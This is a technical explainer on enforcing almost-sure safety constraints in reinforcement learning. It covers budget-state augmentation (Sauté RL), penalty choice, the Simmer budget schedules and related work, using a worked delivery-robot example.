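# Enforcing Almost-Sure Constraints in Reinforcement Learning: Budget States, Action Masks and Shields

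## What it means for a limit to hold on every run

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a control program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires some other quantity, such as damage, fuel use or time spent in a dangerous area, to stay within a limit. In the most common version, the limit applies to the average over many runs, so any single run may exceed it. An almost-sure constraint is stricter because it requires the limit to hold with probability one, so the runs that break it have a total probability of zero.

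Limiting the average is enough for some tasks. For example, a cooling system that uses too much power one day can use less the next. It is not enough when a single violation may be catastrophic, as in planetary exploration, an example given in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023). *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) gives the example of a car, which stops when it runs out of fuel even if the expected amount left is positive.

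Engineers can enforce an almost-sure constraint in a few ways. They can add how much of the limit remains to the information the agent acts on, remove the actions that would use more than remains (an action mask), or place a separate component between the agent and its environment that blocks or replaces unsafe actions (a shield). All of these methods require a precise mathematical statement of the limit.

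### A decision process with a cost

The standard model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$ for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A run, or episode, is one passage through the process from beginning to end.

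A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A stationary policy uses the current state alone, and so has the form $\pi(a \mid s)$; a history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened in the run so far. Ordinary RL looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $H$ is the last step.

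A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with a cost $c_t \ge 0$ at each step and a condition on those costs. In the simplest case, each step's cost is 0 or 1 and the total is a damage count. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven common forms of the condition in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

A delivery robot provides an example small enough to work out by hand. It begins at Start and makes at most two decisions.

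| State | Action | Leads to | Reward | Chance of one damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | long | Goal | 2 | 0 |
| Start | short | Corridor | 0 | 0.1 |
| Corridor | push | Goal | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corridor | retreat | Goal | 0 | 0 |

The long route is safe but earns little. The short route goes through a crowded corridor, where the robot can push through for a large reward or retreat and arrive too late to earn anything. The two chances of damage are independent. The safety budget, which is the total damage allowed in one run, is 1.

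### An average, a probability or a certainty

With a budget $B$, an expected-cost constraint bounds the mean of the total cost:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} c_t\Big] \le B.$$

A chance constraint bounds the share of runs that exceed the budget by some small number $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} c_t > B\Big] \le \delta.$$

An almost-sure constraint sets that share to zero:

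$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} c_t \le B\Big] = 1.$$

If the robot always goes short and always pushes, it earns 10 in every run. Its expected damage is $0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3$, far below the budget of 1, but it suffers both damages, and so exceeds the budget, in $0.1 \times 0.2 = 2\%$ of runs. This policy therefore meets the expected-cost constraint and a chance constraint with $\delta = 5\%$, but fails the almost-sure constraint.

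A policy that stays within its budget almost surely also does so on average and with any required probability. The converse does not hold. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning (2026)* notes that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still produce isolated unsafe actions. Sootla and colleagues, in *Saute RL* (2022), call the almost-sure constraint much stronger than a limit on either the average cost or the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst runs.

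Expected-cost and chance constraints also differ from each other, although an expected-cost limit can enforce a chance constraint. The probability of ever entering a forbidden area is at most the expected number of steps spent there, so limiting that expected number to 0.05 guarantees at least a 95% chance of staying out. But this limit also excludes some policies that meet the 95% target, such as one that enters in 1% of runs and stays for ten steps each time. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this difference as a reason to handle chance constraints directly, since a robotics engineer usually wants to bound the probability of a collision over the whole episode.

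Many algorithms limit the average cost rather than the cost of each run, mostly because the average is convenient. An expected total cost has the same mathematical structure as an expected total reward, so an ordinary RL algorithm can optimize a single sum that combines the two. Lagrangian methods, for example, subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight until the average cost meets its limit.

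A tighter limit on expected damage still allows violations unless the limit is zero, and then the robot never takes the short route. Suppose the designer cuts the limit from 1 to 0.15. Under the best policy for the new limit, the robot takes the short route in half of all runs and pushes every time it gets to the corridor. Its average reward is 6, because half of the runs earn 10 and half earn 2. However, 1% of all runs still end with two damages. Any other positive limit below 0.3 leads to the same kind of policy: the robot takes the short route in only some runs, but when it does, it pushes regardless of earlier damage.

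McMahan and Zhu prove a general version of this for what they call anytime constraints, which require the accumulated cost to stay within the budget at every moment of the run, almost surely. Optimal policies for expected-cost or chance constraints can violate an anytime constraint by an arbitrary amount, and lowering the budget enough to prevent this can make the resulting policy's reward arbitrarily poor.

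*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the gap clearly with an example that has two actions and one state besides the end state. Going left brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and the agent stays where it is. Going right ends the episode. Castellano and colleagues compare the best policy under an expected-damage limit $c$ with the best policy under an almost-sure budget $\Delta$.

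With $c = 5$, the first of these goes left with probability $c/(1+c) = 5/6$ at every step, which makes the expected damage exactly 5, but the damage varies widely between runs. One run in six ends at once with no damage and no reward. A run exceeds 5 damages if the agent goes left at least six times in a row, which has probability $(5/6)^6$, or about 33%, and about 13% of runs exceed 10. With $\Delta = 5$, the almost-sure policy goes left five times and then right, so every run has 5 damages and a reward of 5. The first policy also has an average reward of 5, so in this example enforcing the limit on every run doesn't reduce the average reward.

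That is not typical. Wachi, Shen and Sui expect the reward under almost-sure constraints to be lower as a rule, because fewer policies qualify.

### Why only the possible matters

The support of a probability distribution is the set of outcomes with positive probability, including an outcome with probability one in a million. In a finite model, whether a policy keeps an almost-sure limit depends only on the supports.

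The probability of a finite run is the product of the probabilities of its actions and transitions, so it is positive whenever every factor is positive. A policy therefore has zero probability of violation if and only if it leaves open no chain of possible steps that ends over budget. How small the positive probabilities are makes no difference. If push caused damage once in a million attempts instead of once in five, the robot that always pushes would exceed its budget in one run in ten million, and it would still fail the almost-sure constraint.

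The argument extends to runs with no fixed end, because an agent that goes over budget or enters a forbidden state does so at some definite step. If no finite run can contain such a step, no infinite run can either. Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, recall the general result that in a finite MDP, the set of states from which some policy can almost surely stay safe depends only on the supports and can be computed in polynomial time. They add that for safety, almost-sure satisfaction coincides with sure satisfaction, which means that no possible run breaks the rule.

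Sure and almost-sure satisfaction coincide for rules of the form "never do X", but they can differ for rules of the form "eventually do Y". Doyen and Guha (2026), in *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games*, use the example of a network that loses each message with probability $p$. A sender who keeps repeating the message fails $k$ times in a row with probability $p^k$, which shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows, so delivery is almost sure. It is not sure, because the network could lose every copy in an endless run. The answers to the questions that Doyen and Guha study still depend only on the supports, meaning which outcomes have positive probability, and not on the exact probabilities. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) recalls a similar fact for parity objectives, a broad class of conditions on infinite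 runs.

A learning agent does not have to estimate the probabilities of damage accurately to compute safe budgets. Castellano and colleagues show that an estimated model is good enough once it contains exactly the transitions that are possible in reality. But a model that omits even one rare transition fails this condition, and a data set of ordinary size may well not contain that transition.

The restriction to finite models also matters. If a robot's position is subject to Gaussian noise, the robot could be in any region of space after a single step, with positive probability. No policy can then keep it out of a forbidden region with probability one. The requirement can be met only if the designer assumes bounded noise.

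### Safe after training and safe during training

Training can break the limit thousands of times and still produce a policy that stays within it. These violations may not matter in a simulator, but they do on a physical robot.

The survey by Wachi, Shen and Sui sorts algorithms by this criterion. Its table lists no safety guarantee, either during training or afterwards, for several of the best-known methods for expected-cost constraints. *Saute RL* and a related method, Simmer, which use almost-sure budgets, have a guarantee only after convergence, once learning has settled on its final policy. Most of the methods for limits that apply at each step have one in both phases. So an algorithm designed for an "almost sure" constraint is not necessarily safe from its first attempt.

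Before the robot has learned anything, it might pick each action with probability one half. The probability that it goes short, suffers damage, pushes and suffers damage again is then $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5\%$. If it kept acting at random for a thousand practice runs, about five would exceed the budget.

Claims about safety "throughout training" can concern the policies or the runs. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every intermediate policy in their method stays close to satisfying its constraint if training starts with a policy that satisfies it. But their constraint is itself an average or a probability, so an individual training run may still exceed the limit. Other results bound the total violation accumulated during learning. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) derives a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$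 over $T$ steps, up to logarithmic factors and with high probability. The average violation per step then tends to zero, but the bound on the total keeps growing.

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) set a stricter goal of no violations at any step of any run, including during training. Their agent does not know the cost function in advance, so it estimates each action's cost with a margin of error and takes only actions for which the estimate plus the margin stays below the limit. If no action qualifies, an emergency stop returns the agent to the initial state. The resulting guarantee holds with high probability, which is weaker than probability one, and they explain why. If costs followed no regular pattern, trying one action would give the agent no information about another, so without prior knowledge it could not be certain about anything it had not yet tried. Guaranteeing the limit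 with probability one from the first run therefore requires knowing beforehand which outcomes are possible.

### Budgets, forbidden states and temporal rules

Safety requirements take different forms. A budget limits a total, such as at most one damage per run. A forbidden set lists states that the agent must never enter, such as a stairwell. A temporal rule restricts the order or timing of events, such as no pushing after a damage until a repair. Engineers often write temporal rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and can translate many of them into an automaton that tracks the run.

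The term "state constraint" can mislead. Wachi, Shen and Sui use it for a bound on the expected number of visits to unsafe states, with later visits discounted, so the usual version permits some visits. The constraint forbids them almost surely only when the bound is zero, because a quantity that is never negative can have an average of zero only if it equals zero with probability one.

This makes it possible to turn a budget into a set of forbidden states. Let $K_t$ be the remaining budget, which is the safety budget minus the cost incurred so far:

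$$K_0 = B, \qquad K_{t+1} = K_t - c_t.$$

Because costs are never negative, the total cost stays within $B$ exactly when the remaining budget $K_t$ never falls below zero. An augmented state $(s, K)$ pairs the environment's state with the remaining budget, and the constraint forbids every augmented state with $K < 0$. If the costs and the budget are whole numbers, the permitted values of $K$ are the whole numbers from 0 to $B$, so a finite model remains finite.

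The robot begins in (Start, 1). The short route takes it to (Corridor, 0) if it is damaged and to (Corridor, 1) if it is not. Pushing from (Corridor, 0) may take it to (Goal, −1), the only forbidden augmented state in the example. Requiring at most one damage per run is therefore the same as requiring that the robot never reach (Goal, −1).

Castellano and colleagues use this translation to write the almost-sure problem in the form of an ordinary expected-cost constraint. They define a damage signal that equals 1 only when the agent exceeds its budget, and require the expected sum of that signal to be zero. The constraint is still strict because the limit is zero and the states now include the remaining budget. *Saute RL* uses the same pair of state and remaining budget, and reshapes the reward so that a standard learning algorithm avoids exceeding the budget.

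One can also read the remaining budget as a limit on each step, $c_t \le K_t$. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that cumulative limits, state limits and fixed per-step limits all reduce to a per-step limit that changes over time. They also warn that the agent may reach a state where every available action exceeds the current limit. If the corridor had no retreat, a robot with one damage already counted would have to push and might exceed its budget, even though going short had seemed to fit within it at the time. Checking only the next step is therefore not enough. A sound check uses the minimal required budget of an action, which is the smallest amount that covers the action and everything that may have to follow it.

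Some costs can be negative, as when a car refuels, so the tank could have run empty during a journey even if the total is acceptable at the end. McMahan and Zhu therefore apply their constraint at every intermediate moment.

### Why the state alone is not enough

In an unconstrained MDP, some stationary policy, which chooses actions based only on the current state, earns as much as any history-dependent one. The same holds under expected-cost constraints, because expected reward and cost depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, and a stationary policy with the right probabilities can reproduce those frequencies.

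Almost-sure constraints break this pattern. Castellano and colleagues call a class of policies adequate if, for every history-dependent policy that keeps the limit, the class contains one that also keeps it and has the same expected reward. Their left/right example proves that stationary policies are not adequate. A stationary policy that goes left with probability $p$ exceeds 5 damages with probability $p^6$, which is only one in a million for $p = 0.1$ but is positive for every $p > 0$. The only stationary policy that keeps the limit therefore goes right at once and collects the least reward.

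In that example a clock could replace memory, since the agent could go left for five steps and then stop. A clock does not help the delivery robot, because it always reaches the corridor at the same time and must base its action there on whether the first step caused damage.

| Policy | Average reward | Expected damage | Runs over budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short, then always push | 10 | 0.3 | 2% |
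| Short, then push with probability 0.9 | 9 | 0.28 | 1.8% |
| Short, then push only if there is no damage yet | 9 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Long | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The policy that uses the remaining budget pushes from (Corridor, 1) and retreats from (Corridor, 0). Nine runs in ten reach the corridor undamaged and earn 10, for an average of 9. A stationary policy that doesn't know the budget must use the same action probabilities in both cases. If it has a positive probability of both taking the short route and pushing, a run can be damaged twice, which breaks the limit. It can stay safe by taking the short route and always retreating, which earns 0, or by taking the long route, which earns 2. The best safe policy of this kind therefore earns 2.

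The second row of the table shows that two robots can have the same average reward and the same expected damage but differ in how often they break the limit. A robot that pushes in 90% of its corridor visits, chosen at random, breaks the limit in 1.8% of runs, while a robot that pushes in the right 90% never does. A method that uses only the two averages can't tell these robots apart.

The gap between the two policies' values, here 9 and 2, has no upper bound in general. If the reward for pushing were 1,000 instead of 10, the budget-aware policy would have a value of 900 and the best safe stationary policy would still have a value of 2. McMahan and Zhu prove that policies without a memory of cost can be arbitrarily suboptimal even in a process with one state, two actions and two steps. Randomising the policy does not make up for the missing memory. They show that under anytime constraints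 any randomised policy has a deterministic counterpart with no more cost and at least as much reward, whereas expected-cost and chance constraints typically need randomised policies, like the one that goes left with probability 5/6.

McMahan and Zhu also show that the best achievable reward can jump when the budget changes slightly. The robot's best safe reward is 2 with a budget of 0, 9 with a budget of 1 and 10 with a budget of 2. Damage comes in whole units, so a budget of 0.99 permits no more than a budget of 0, and lowering the budget from 1 to 0.99 cuts the best safe reward from 9 to 2.

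## Adding the remaining budget to the agent's state

The delivery robot can earn 9 on average if its policy takes the remaining budget into account, but only 2 if it doesn't. An obvious remedy is to let the agent observe the remaining budget. *Sauté RL* (from "safety augmented"), by Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), turned this into a general method. It adds the remaining budget to the state, penalises the agent once it has overspent, and then runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the changed problem. The paper traces the idea to a 2005 control theory paper by Daryin and Kurzhanski, in which the designer knows how the system behaves. Sauté RL doesn't require that knowledge, because the agent learns by trial and error.

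### Updating the budget

Sauté RL allows for a safety discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that makes a cost at step $t$ count for only $\gamma^t$ times its size. The almost-sure constraint is then

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t \le B \quad \text{with probability one.}$$

Let $K_t$ be the budget that remains before step $t$. With a discount, $K_t$ is an awkward thing to show the agent, because how much the next cost takes from it depends on the step number. Sootla and colleagues therefore track the rescaled budget $z_t = K_t / \gamma^t$, which changes by the same rule at every step:

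$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = B.$$

The next value $z_{t+1}$ depends only on the current $z_t$, state and action, so the augmented problem is still a Markov decision process. Dividing the remaining budget by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so the agent has overspent exactly when $z_t < 0$. When $\gamma = 1$, the rescaled budget equals the remaining budget.

Their code also divides every cost by $B$, which puts budgets of different sizes on one scale:

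$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t/B}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = 1.$$

This normalised value is guaranteed to lie between zero and one only if $\gamma = 1$ and the agent stays within budget, although Sootla and colleagues describe it as always lying in that range. It turns negative when the agent exceeds the budget, and with $\gamma < 1$ an untouched budget grows at every step.

### The wrapper and the penalty

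The whole method fits into a wrapper, a layer of code between the learning algorithm and the simulated environment. When an episode starts, the wrapper sets $z$ to 1 and appends it to the observation. At each step it passes the agent's action to the original environment, gets back the next state, the reward and the safety cost, updates $z$, and appends the new value. It also changes the reward:

$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } z_t \ge 0, \\ -n & \text{if } z_t < 0. \end{cases}$$

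Sootla and colleagues minimise a task cost instead of maximising a reward, so they write the penalty as $+n$. The method's main practical advantage is that the learning algorithm needs no change apart from a slightly longer input.

Costs are never negative, so once $z$ falls below zero it stays there, and the agent receives $-n$ at every remaining step. An early violation therefore brings a larger total penalty than a late one. The formula uses the budget from before the action, so a violation on the last action of an episode would bring no penalty. This cannot happen in the theory, where episodes never end. But the delivery robot can only exceed its budget with its last action, so its wrapper has to test the updated budget instead.

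### What the theorems prove

Sootla and colleagues prove three results, and the strongest of them does not apply to the penalty that the wrapper uses.

In deterministic problems, where every action has one possible outcome, the original constrained problem, its Lagrangian form and the augmented problem with an infinite penalty have the same optimal policies (Theorem 1).

Theorem 2 covers random transitions. For any finite $n$, the optimal values of the augmented problem satisfy the Bellman equation, which relates a state's value to the best action's reward and the expected value of the next state. Most RL algorithms depend on this equation. The theorem also implies that some optimal policy needs only the current state and the current $z$. As $n$ grows, the optimal values converge monotonically to those for an infinite penalty. The proof assumes conditions such as bounded task costs, a compact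 set of actions, and transition probabilities that vary continuously.

Only Theorem 3 guarantees almost-sure safety, and it assumes an infinite penalty. If an optimal policy for that problem has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability one and performs at least as well as any other policy that does so. It must stay within the budget because any positive probability of a violation would make its expected cost infinite.

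The theorem applies only when the expected cost is finite. If no policy can keep within the budget, every policy has an infinite expected cost and the theorem does not apply. A wrapper with finite $n$ would still train a policy for such a problem, and its output would not show that the limit was impossible to keep.

### Why a finite penalty guarantees nothing

Software cannot train on infinite rewards, so $n$ has to be a number. Suppose the wrapper subtracts $n$ once when the robot exceeds its budget. In (Corridor, 0), with no budget left, retreating earns 0 and pushing has an expected value of $10 - 0.2n$, which is above zero whenever $n < 50$. With a penalty of 49, then, the optimal policy still pushes. (If the wrapper replaced the reward of 10 with $-n$, as in the formula above, the threshold would be 40.)

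The best value from Start shows how little convergence of values says about safety:

$$V_n = \max(10 - 0.02\,n,\; 9).$$

As $n$ rises from 0 to 50, the value falls from 10 to 9 and then stays there, which is consistent with Theorem 2. At $n = 49$ the value is 9.02, close to its limit, but the robot still exceeds its budget in 2% of runs, as often as with no penalty. The violation rate drops to zero only when $n$ passes 50.

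For this robot a designer could choose $n = 100$, but the necessary penalty depends on the probability of damage. If pushing caused damage once in a million attempts, the penalty would have to exceed 10 million, and a designer who didn't know the probability wouldn't know how large to make the penalty. An exact mask forbids pushing in (Corridor, 0) outright, so the designer doesn't need to know this probability.

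In some problems, no finite penalty rules out violations. Suppose the robot with no budget left can choose a speed $a$ between 0 and 1, earns a reward of $a$, and suffers damage with probability $a^2$. If the penalty for damage is $n$, the robot maximises $a - n a^2$, and the best speed is $a = 1/(2n)$. With $n = 100$, it moves at speed 0.005 and exceeds its budget once in 40,000 attempts on average. A larger penalty makes violations rarer, but only standing still prevents them, and the optimal policy has a positive probability of violation for every finite $n$. The theory in Sauté RL assumes continuous actions, so cases like this are within its scope. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a large $n$ may fail to approximate the almost-sure problem in some settings.

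All of this assumes that training finds the optimal policy. A neural network trained on a finite number of runs only approximates it, and those runs may never include the rare outcome that makes an action unsafe. The survey by Wachi, Shen and Sui credits Sauté RL with a guarantee after convergence. That is fair for the idealised problem with an infinite penalty, but not for a network trained with a finite penalty such as $n = 200$.

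### A discount makes late damage cheap

Discounting damage in a safety budget lets the agent do more damage at later steps, whereas discounting rewards mostly expresses a preference for earlier ones and is harmless for many tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a unit of damage at step 69 counts for about half a unit, so an agent with a budget of 1 that avoids all damage until then can incur two units at that step without exceeding the budget. At step 500, a unit counts for 0.0066, and the same unused budget would cover roughly 150 units.

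The update rule gives the same result, because each division by 0.99 raises an unspent $z$ by about 1%.

With discounting, a large enough budget stops being a constraint. If $\gamma = 0.99$, one damage at every step forever adds up to $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$, so with at most one damage per step, no behaviour can exceed a budget of 100. A designer who means "at most $B$ damages in this run" therefore has to set $\gamma = 1$. Sootla and colleagues did so in all their experiments with Sauté RL, although they define the problem with $\gamma < 1$.

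### The 2022 experiments

Sootla and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of simulated task. In the first, the agent swings up a pendulum and incurs a safety cost while the pole is within 50 degrees of an unsafe angle, which encourages it to swing up from the other side. In the second, it balances a double pendulum, with a similar cost. In the third, a robot arm (the "reacher") has to avoid a region of space. In the fourth, a point-shaped or car-shaped robot from OpenAI's Safety Gym drives to a goal past a hazard. They fixed the Safety Gym layout rather than placing hazards at random, to avoid unsolvable problems.

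They wrapped three standard algorithms that learn without a model of the environment (PPO, TRPO and SAC) and two that learn a model (MBPO and PETS). They compared these with Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC, and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which builds a limit on the average cost into each policy update. They trained with 5 random seeds and evaluated each policy on 100 runs, or 25 for PETS.

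On the pendulum, every evaluation run of the wrapped algorithms stayed within the budget of 30, while the Lagrangian methods and CPO exceeded it in some runs. The wrapped model-based methods also stayed within budget but lost some task performance. Sootla and colleagues call these policies safe with probability one, but a few hundred runs without a violation cannot establish that.

Limiting the average also failed on the double pendulum, where only the starting position is random. Lagrangian TRPO and CPO learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit on average, but individual runs varied widely, and some resembled those of an agent trained with no safety limit.

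The reacher results quantify the same gap. The budget is 10, and the figures come from training data rather than separate evaluation runs.

| Method on the reacher | Average safety cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRPO without a limit | 18.15 | 19.14 | 19.36 |
| CPO | 9.95 | 11.69 | 13.18 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 6.44 | 12.44 | 14.85 |
| Lagrangian with a PID controller | 5.68 | 10.02 | 10.94 |
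| Lagrangian with a limit on conditional value at risk | 7.81 | 13.90 | 17.41 |
| Sauté TRPO | 4.51 | 8.78 | 9.12 |

CPO keeps its average cost just within the limit, at 9.95, as intended, but at least one run in ten had a cost of 11.69 or more. The comparison is slightly unfair to the Lagrangian methods, which had not converged on this task, and more generally to every method in the table that targets an average.

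Safety Gym was harder. Most runs of the wrapped algorithm stayed within the budget of 20, but a few exceeded it, so the trained policies did not meet the almost-sure constraint. The training data for the car also imply violations, though these are easy to miss. Sauté TRPO has an average safety cost of 0.22 and a 99% quantile of zero. At most one run in a hundred can therefore have any cost, and those runs must average at least about 22, which is over the budget. Even a high quantile is a poor summary of compliance with an almost-sure constraint, because it can leave out the runs that violate it.

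In these runs, Sauté TRPO was safer and earned only slightly less reward on average, with 2.81 on the car task against 2.91 for both CPO and Lagrangian TRPO. In the separate evaluation, a few runs in which the agent prioritised safety over the task lowered the average performance. Independent benchmarks of Sauté variants show a larger loss of reward.

### Which part does the work

Sootla and colleagues then removed the components one at a time. Without the penalty, the double-pendulum agent behaved much like one trained with no limit, since nothing discouraged it from overspending. With the penalty but without the budget in the state, it became too cautious, leaving much of the budget unspent and doing worse at the task. An agent that can't observe how much budget remains has to choose actions that are acceptable for every likely amount, as the delivery robot does when it takes the long route.

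On the single pendulum, removing the budget from the state did little harm. Every run started from almost the same position, so the remaining budget at any moment was about the same in all of them, and observing it added little information. Sootla and colleagues remark that the value of the extra state is easy to miss in such a test.

They also varied the penalty on the double pendulum, with a budget of 40. In the table, the return is the negative of their task cost, so higher is better.

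| Penalty $n$ | Average return | 95% quantile of safety cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 74.87 | 39.68 |
| 10 | 71.68 | 39.47 |
| 100 | 79.29 | 39.69 |
| 1,000 | 83.95 | 39.40 |
| 10,000 | 78.95 | 39.50 |
| 100,000 | 76.42 | 39.45 |

Even $n = 0$ penalizes overspending, because the wrapper then replaces the reward with zero for the rest of the episode. Raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with outlying safety costs, but the outliers returned at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute their return to numerical problems, since a network that also has to fit values in the tens of thousands will not reliably resolve small differences in the task cost, which lies between zero and one at each step.

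So in theory the penalty should keep increasing, but in practice learning gets worse beyond some point. The differences in the table are modest, and $n = 200$, the value used in the main experiments, worked well enough on this task, though it would not work for a robot that needs a penalty of 10 million.

### One policy for several budgets

Because the budget enters as the starting value of $z$, a user can change it after training. Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60 and evaluated them with budgets of 40 and 80. Apart from some outlying runs, the policies performed close to those trained for those budgets. Safety improved when they drew a new budget between 5 and 100 for each training episode.

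The wrapper has to normalise costs by the same divisor in every run. If it divides each run's costs by that run's own budget, every run starts at $z = 1$ and the agent cannot tell a budget of 5 from one of 100. With a fixed divisor of 60, a run with a budget of 40 starts at $z = 2/3$, and one with a budget of 80 starts at $z = 4/3$, a value that never occurs in training if every training run has a budget of 60.

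Each further constraint adds another number to the state, and Sootla and colleagues did not test problems with more than one constraint. A larger state also means more to learn. The robot's chance of damage from pushing is 0.2 whatever its budget, but a standard algorithm has to learn this mostly separately for (Corridor, 0) and (Corridor, 1). Sootla and colleagues suggest exploiting the budget's known update rule, but leave this to later work.

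The agent can still exceed its budget during training, because it receives the penalty only after overspending. It learns to stay within the budget from these violations.

### Raising the budget during training

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) address that problem in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* with a method called Simmer, which starts training with a budget well below the real one and raises it gradually. They based it on their observation that training with a lower budget usually produced a smaller burst of safety costs at the beginning.

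The robot example shows why this can help. Suppose the robot practises with a budget of 0, although its real budget is 1. If it takes the short route without damage, it arrives in (Corridor, 0), where pushing may exceed the practice budget. If it does, the robot receives the penalty and learns to retreat from that state, but damage has occurred only once, which the real limit permits. When the budget later rises to 1 and the robot reaches (Corridor, 0) after a first instance of damage, it has already learned to retreat.

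Simmer can't make the robot's first runs safer, because the robot acts at random on those runs whatever the budget. On each of them, the robot still has a 0.5% chance of being damaged twice.

A fixed schedule of rising budgets can't react when things go wrong, so Simmer has two ways of adjusting it. One is a PI controller, a standard device from control engineering. After each round of training it compares a reference budget with the highest cost of any run in that round, and calls the difference the error $e_k$. The next budget is

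$$d_{k+1} = d_k + \text{clip}\Big(K_p\, e_k + K_i \sum_{i \le k} e_i\Big),$$

where the clip keeps any single change small and the sum covers a window of recent rounds. The first term reacts to the latest error and the second to errors that persist. With the gains that Sootla and colleagues used on the pendulum, 0.01 and 0.005, a first overshoot of 6 would lower the budget by just 0.09. (Their full version also smooths the error and stops the sum from building up while the clip is active.)

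The other way is to learn the schedule with a small Q-learning algorithm, which estimates the long-term value of each choice from experience. After each round, the algorithm lowers, keeps or raises the budget. It earns a reward of 2 for lowering the budget when costs were well above it, or for raising the budget when costs were well below it. Other choices earn 1 or −1.

On the pendulum, both versions had substantially fewer training runs over budget than Sauté PPO. The PI version did better, but someone has to supply it with a sensible schedule. Both still had an initial burst of violations, which Sootla and colleagues regard as unavoidable for a method that starts without knowledge of the environment. They offer no provable guarantee and note that Simmer needs more data because it learns a series of policies before the final one. The agent must also be able to solve the task with every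 budget in the schedule.

Their larger tests, on the Safety Gym benchmark, limit the average cost instead of the cost of each run. They raised the budget from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 and compared the result with the same Lagrangian method at a constant 25. On the task in which the point robot drives to a goal, the safety cost over the whole of training fell from 2.51 to 1.77 per hundred steps, and the final return fell from 26.23 to 25.24. The reduction in safety cost is real, but the lower average budget could explain it. If the four stages were equally long, the budget averaged 17.5, or 70% of 25, and a learner that used its full budget at every stage would show about the same reduction, since 1.77 is about 70% of 2.51.

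The paper also reports that the budget state helps under average limits, even without a schedule. On the pendulum, Lagrangian PPO had trouble converging without the budget state, but kept the average within the limit for almost all of training once it was added. An average limit does not require this memory in a finite model, so the budget state presumably helps with learning. It lets the agent follow the budget as it shrinks, instead of finding out about a violation when the episode is over.

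### Budget states for long-run averages

Later work has kept the extra state and changed the penalty. The September 2026 paper *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* deals with tasks that never end, where the limit applies to a long-run average. Its state variable $z$ records the accumulated violation, so here a positive value is bad. A step that does better than the limit requires lowers $z$ again. The reshaped reward is

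$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \Phi(z_t) - \Phi(z_{t+1}),$$

with a function $\Phi$ known as a Huber potential:

$$\Phi(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z \le 0, \\ \Lambda z^2/(2W) & 0 < z \le W, \\ \Lambda (z - W/2) & z > W. \end{cases}$$

The penalty for a further unit of violation starts near zero, rises as violations accumulate, and never exceeds $\Lambda$. The algorithm sets $\Lambda$ to 2 divided by the margin by which some policy is known to satisfy the constraint. With a margin of 0.1, the penalty is at most 20 units of reward per unit of violation.

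When the reshaped rewards are added up, the intermediate values of $\Phi$ cancel, leaving the ordinary reward minus $\Phi$ of the final $z$. Because only the final balance counts, an agent can accumulate violations and offset them later, which an almost-sure budget forbids. The bounded penalty gives up Sauté RL's strict limit. In return, the paper provides bounds of order $\sqrt{T}$ on both the total violation during learning and the lost reward.

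The budget state helps the proof in two ways. First, the reward function stays fixed and only the state changes, whereas a Lagrangian method keeps changing the weight on the cost and therefore the reward that the agent is trying to maximise. Second, because the rule for updating $z$ is known, the algorithm pools all its experience of an action in a given state, whatever $z$ was at the time. Sootla and colleagues had hoped for this saving in data in 2022. The method relies on a finite model with known costs, and its planning step takes a number of operations that grows with $T^{5/2}$. The experiment uses a small artificial problem, with 32,000 steps and ten repetitions.

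### Budget states for language models

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to text generated by a language model. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). A second model, trained to recognise harmful text, assigns a safety cost to the partial answer, and the remaining budget is updated by the same rule as in Sauté RL. Haitham Bou Ammar and Jun Wang worked on both methods.

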